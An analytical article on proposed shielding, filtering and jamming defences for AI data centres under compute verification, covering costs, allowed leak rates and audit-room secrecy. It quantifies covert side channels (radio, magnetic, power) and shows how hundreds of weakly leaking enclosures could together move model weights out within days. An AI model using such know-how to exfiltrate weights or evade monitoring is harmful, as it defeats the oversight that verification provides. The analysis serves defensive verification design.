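False alarms could undermine that deterrent. If a site had 350 enclosures and each produced one false alarm a year, guards would have to investigate nearly one a day. A cheat could also hide a weak radio signal among a sensor's normal errors. A commenter on *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute* raised a similar objection about AI screening programs.

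### What the defences would cost

MIRI estimates that parts for the defences would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or 0.1 to 0.5% of the roughly $32 million that the racks themselves cost. A site with 200,000 chips would need about 347 such groups of 576 chips each, so the parts would cost $12 million to $52 million in total.

The steel for an enclosure costs only about $310 to $445 before cutting and assembly. Power filters are probably the largest expense and the least certain. Manufacturers make most TEMPEST filters to order and by hand, so current prices are a poor guide to the cost of mass production. MIRI got its lower figure by doubling the total price of the main components to allow for assembly and testing.

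Both figures assume production for AI data centres worldwide. They exclude the cost of guards and destroyed racks, and they seem too low for training clusters. MIRI estimates that the converters for such a cluster would cost a single-digit percentage of the server cost. Even 1% would be $320,000 per group, more than twice the upper estimate for all the defences.

Nobody has tested the complete design. In June, a month after the survey, Cankaya wrote that engineers had still not demonstrated look-through jamming (listening through one's own noise) in hardware for this purpose. He also called rooms built to TEMPEST standards unsuitable for mass deployment and asked for teams of specialists to attack a prototype. The published experiments support several individual defences, but they don't show how well a cheap enclosure full of hot, noisy servers would perform.

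### Are a few kilobits a second harmless?

MIRI doesn't try to stop every bit. It would accept a few kilobits a second because such a slow channel is nearly useless for stealing a large model or training one across several enclosures. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, contains 560 billion bits. At 5 kilobits a second, sending it takes

560,000,000,000 / 5,000 = 112 million seconds, or about 3.5 years.

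A thief could shorten this time by compressing the model first. Compressing it to a quarter of its size would cut the time to under eleven months. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines this danger.

The argument is stronger for training. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes a test of DiLoCo, a training method that lets separate groups of chips exchange updates only occasionally. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on two servers, which exchanged updates every 500 steps. DiLoCo reduced the traffic between them from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. At 5 kilobits a second, sending even 100 gigabytes would take five years.

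But a group of eight racks contains 576 chips that can communicate freely inside the enclosure. The prover could train a smaller model there without using the hidden channel, run it on the spot, and send out only the results. An outside limit on the computation itself would help. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* derives such a limit from the electricity a chip uses and tests it with measurements on Nvidia A100 chips. The limit is tighter if the prover must declare which number format it uses.

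Sending text takes far less capacity than sending a model's weights. At two bytes per token, 5 kilobits a second carries about 310 tokens a second, or 27 million a day. A 10,000-token report on a secret experiment would leave in 32 seconds. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that text compresses much better than model weights, so a cap on the total data leaving a data centre can be strict enough to hinder weight theft while still letting answers through. Such a cap could also let out the forbidden answers a verifier wants to stop.

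The three-year figure is also for only one channel. MIRI's proposed limit applies to each server rack or group of racks, and a large site has hundreds of these. The table shows what happens if each of the 347 enclosures leaks 5 kilobits a second.

| Leaking at 5 kilobits/s | Total rate | Time to send the 70-billion-parameter model | Text per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One enclosure | 5,000 bits/s | 3.5 years | 27 million tokens |
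| All 347 enclosures | 1.7 million bits/s | 3.7 days | 9.4 billion tokens |

The senders can reach this total while sharing the same frequencies. When signals are far below the noise, the Shannon–Hartley limit grows almost in proportion to their combined power, so 347 weak senders can together deliver nearly 347 times as much data to one receiver as one could. The senders have to divide the model among themselves, and the building's outer walls and the guarded area around it make it harder for their signals to reach a receiver.

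To keep the whole site below 5 kilobits a second, the verifier would have to limit each enclosure to about 14 bits a second. For radio, this takes another 25 dB of suppression, either at every enclosure or from a second shield around the whole building. MIRI calls the data centre the largest perimeter to protect, but its worked example concentrates on the groups of racks.

The total leakage should also be in proportion to the limits on the official link. Cankaya estimated that about 100 bits a second could get past a well-restricted tap. If the enclosures leaked 1.7 million bits a second, 17,000 times as much, removing the last few bits from the packet headers would achieve little. Without exact replay, however, the choice of words in the model's answers could carry about 40 million bits a second and would be the more urgent problem.

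### A stricter limit for the auditing environment

Leaking even a few kilobits would be too much in the auditing environment, because the verifier's own machines handle the prover's secrets there and, as Cankaya warns, even a single-digit number of bits could matter. At 5 kilobits a second, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about a twentieth of a second.

Paths that hardly matter for a data centre therefore become important. MIRI leaves magnetic signals out of its main defences because they are slow. In one experiment, a magnetic signal carried 40 bits a second through a metal cage over 1.5 metres. At that rate, sending the 70-billion-parameter model would take over 400 years, but sending the key would take less than seven seconds.

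Noise and shielding alone are unlikely to hold leakage to 8 bits a year. In a 1-gigahertz band, that limit requires a signal about 158 dB below the noise, compared with 62 dB for a limit of 1 kilobit a second. If the secrets were in the room for only one hour a week and the machines erased them completely afterwards, the signal could be 22 dB stronger. Cankaya and colleagues think it is probably futile to try to make it impossible for even single bits to escape, although they were writing about the data centre's own leaks.

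The prover has some advantages in the auditing environment, where the suspected sender is the verifier. The verifier has to get a receiver past the prover's guards or listen from outside, and in open space a radio signal weakens by 60 dB between one metre and one kilometre. In the rest of the data centre, the suspected sender controls the building and can place receivers wherever the inspectors fail to look.

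The environment is also small, perhaps only three racks, so the prover could afford a room built to the 100 dB standard. However, according to In Compliance Magazine, no door on the market meets both the acoustic requirements for a SCIF and the NSA's radio requirements, so builders fit two doors. Power remains difficult because a filter that lets mains electricity in also lets slow signals out. In the software experiment, changes in a processor's power use carried 1,000 bits a second, enough to send the key in about a quarter of a second. For short audits, the prover could unplug the power cable and run the machines on batteries inside the room.
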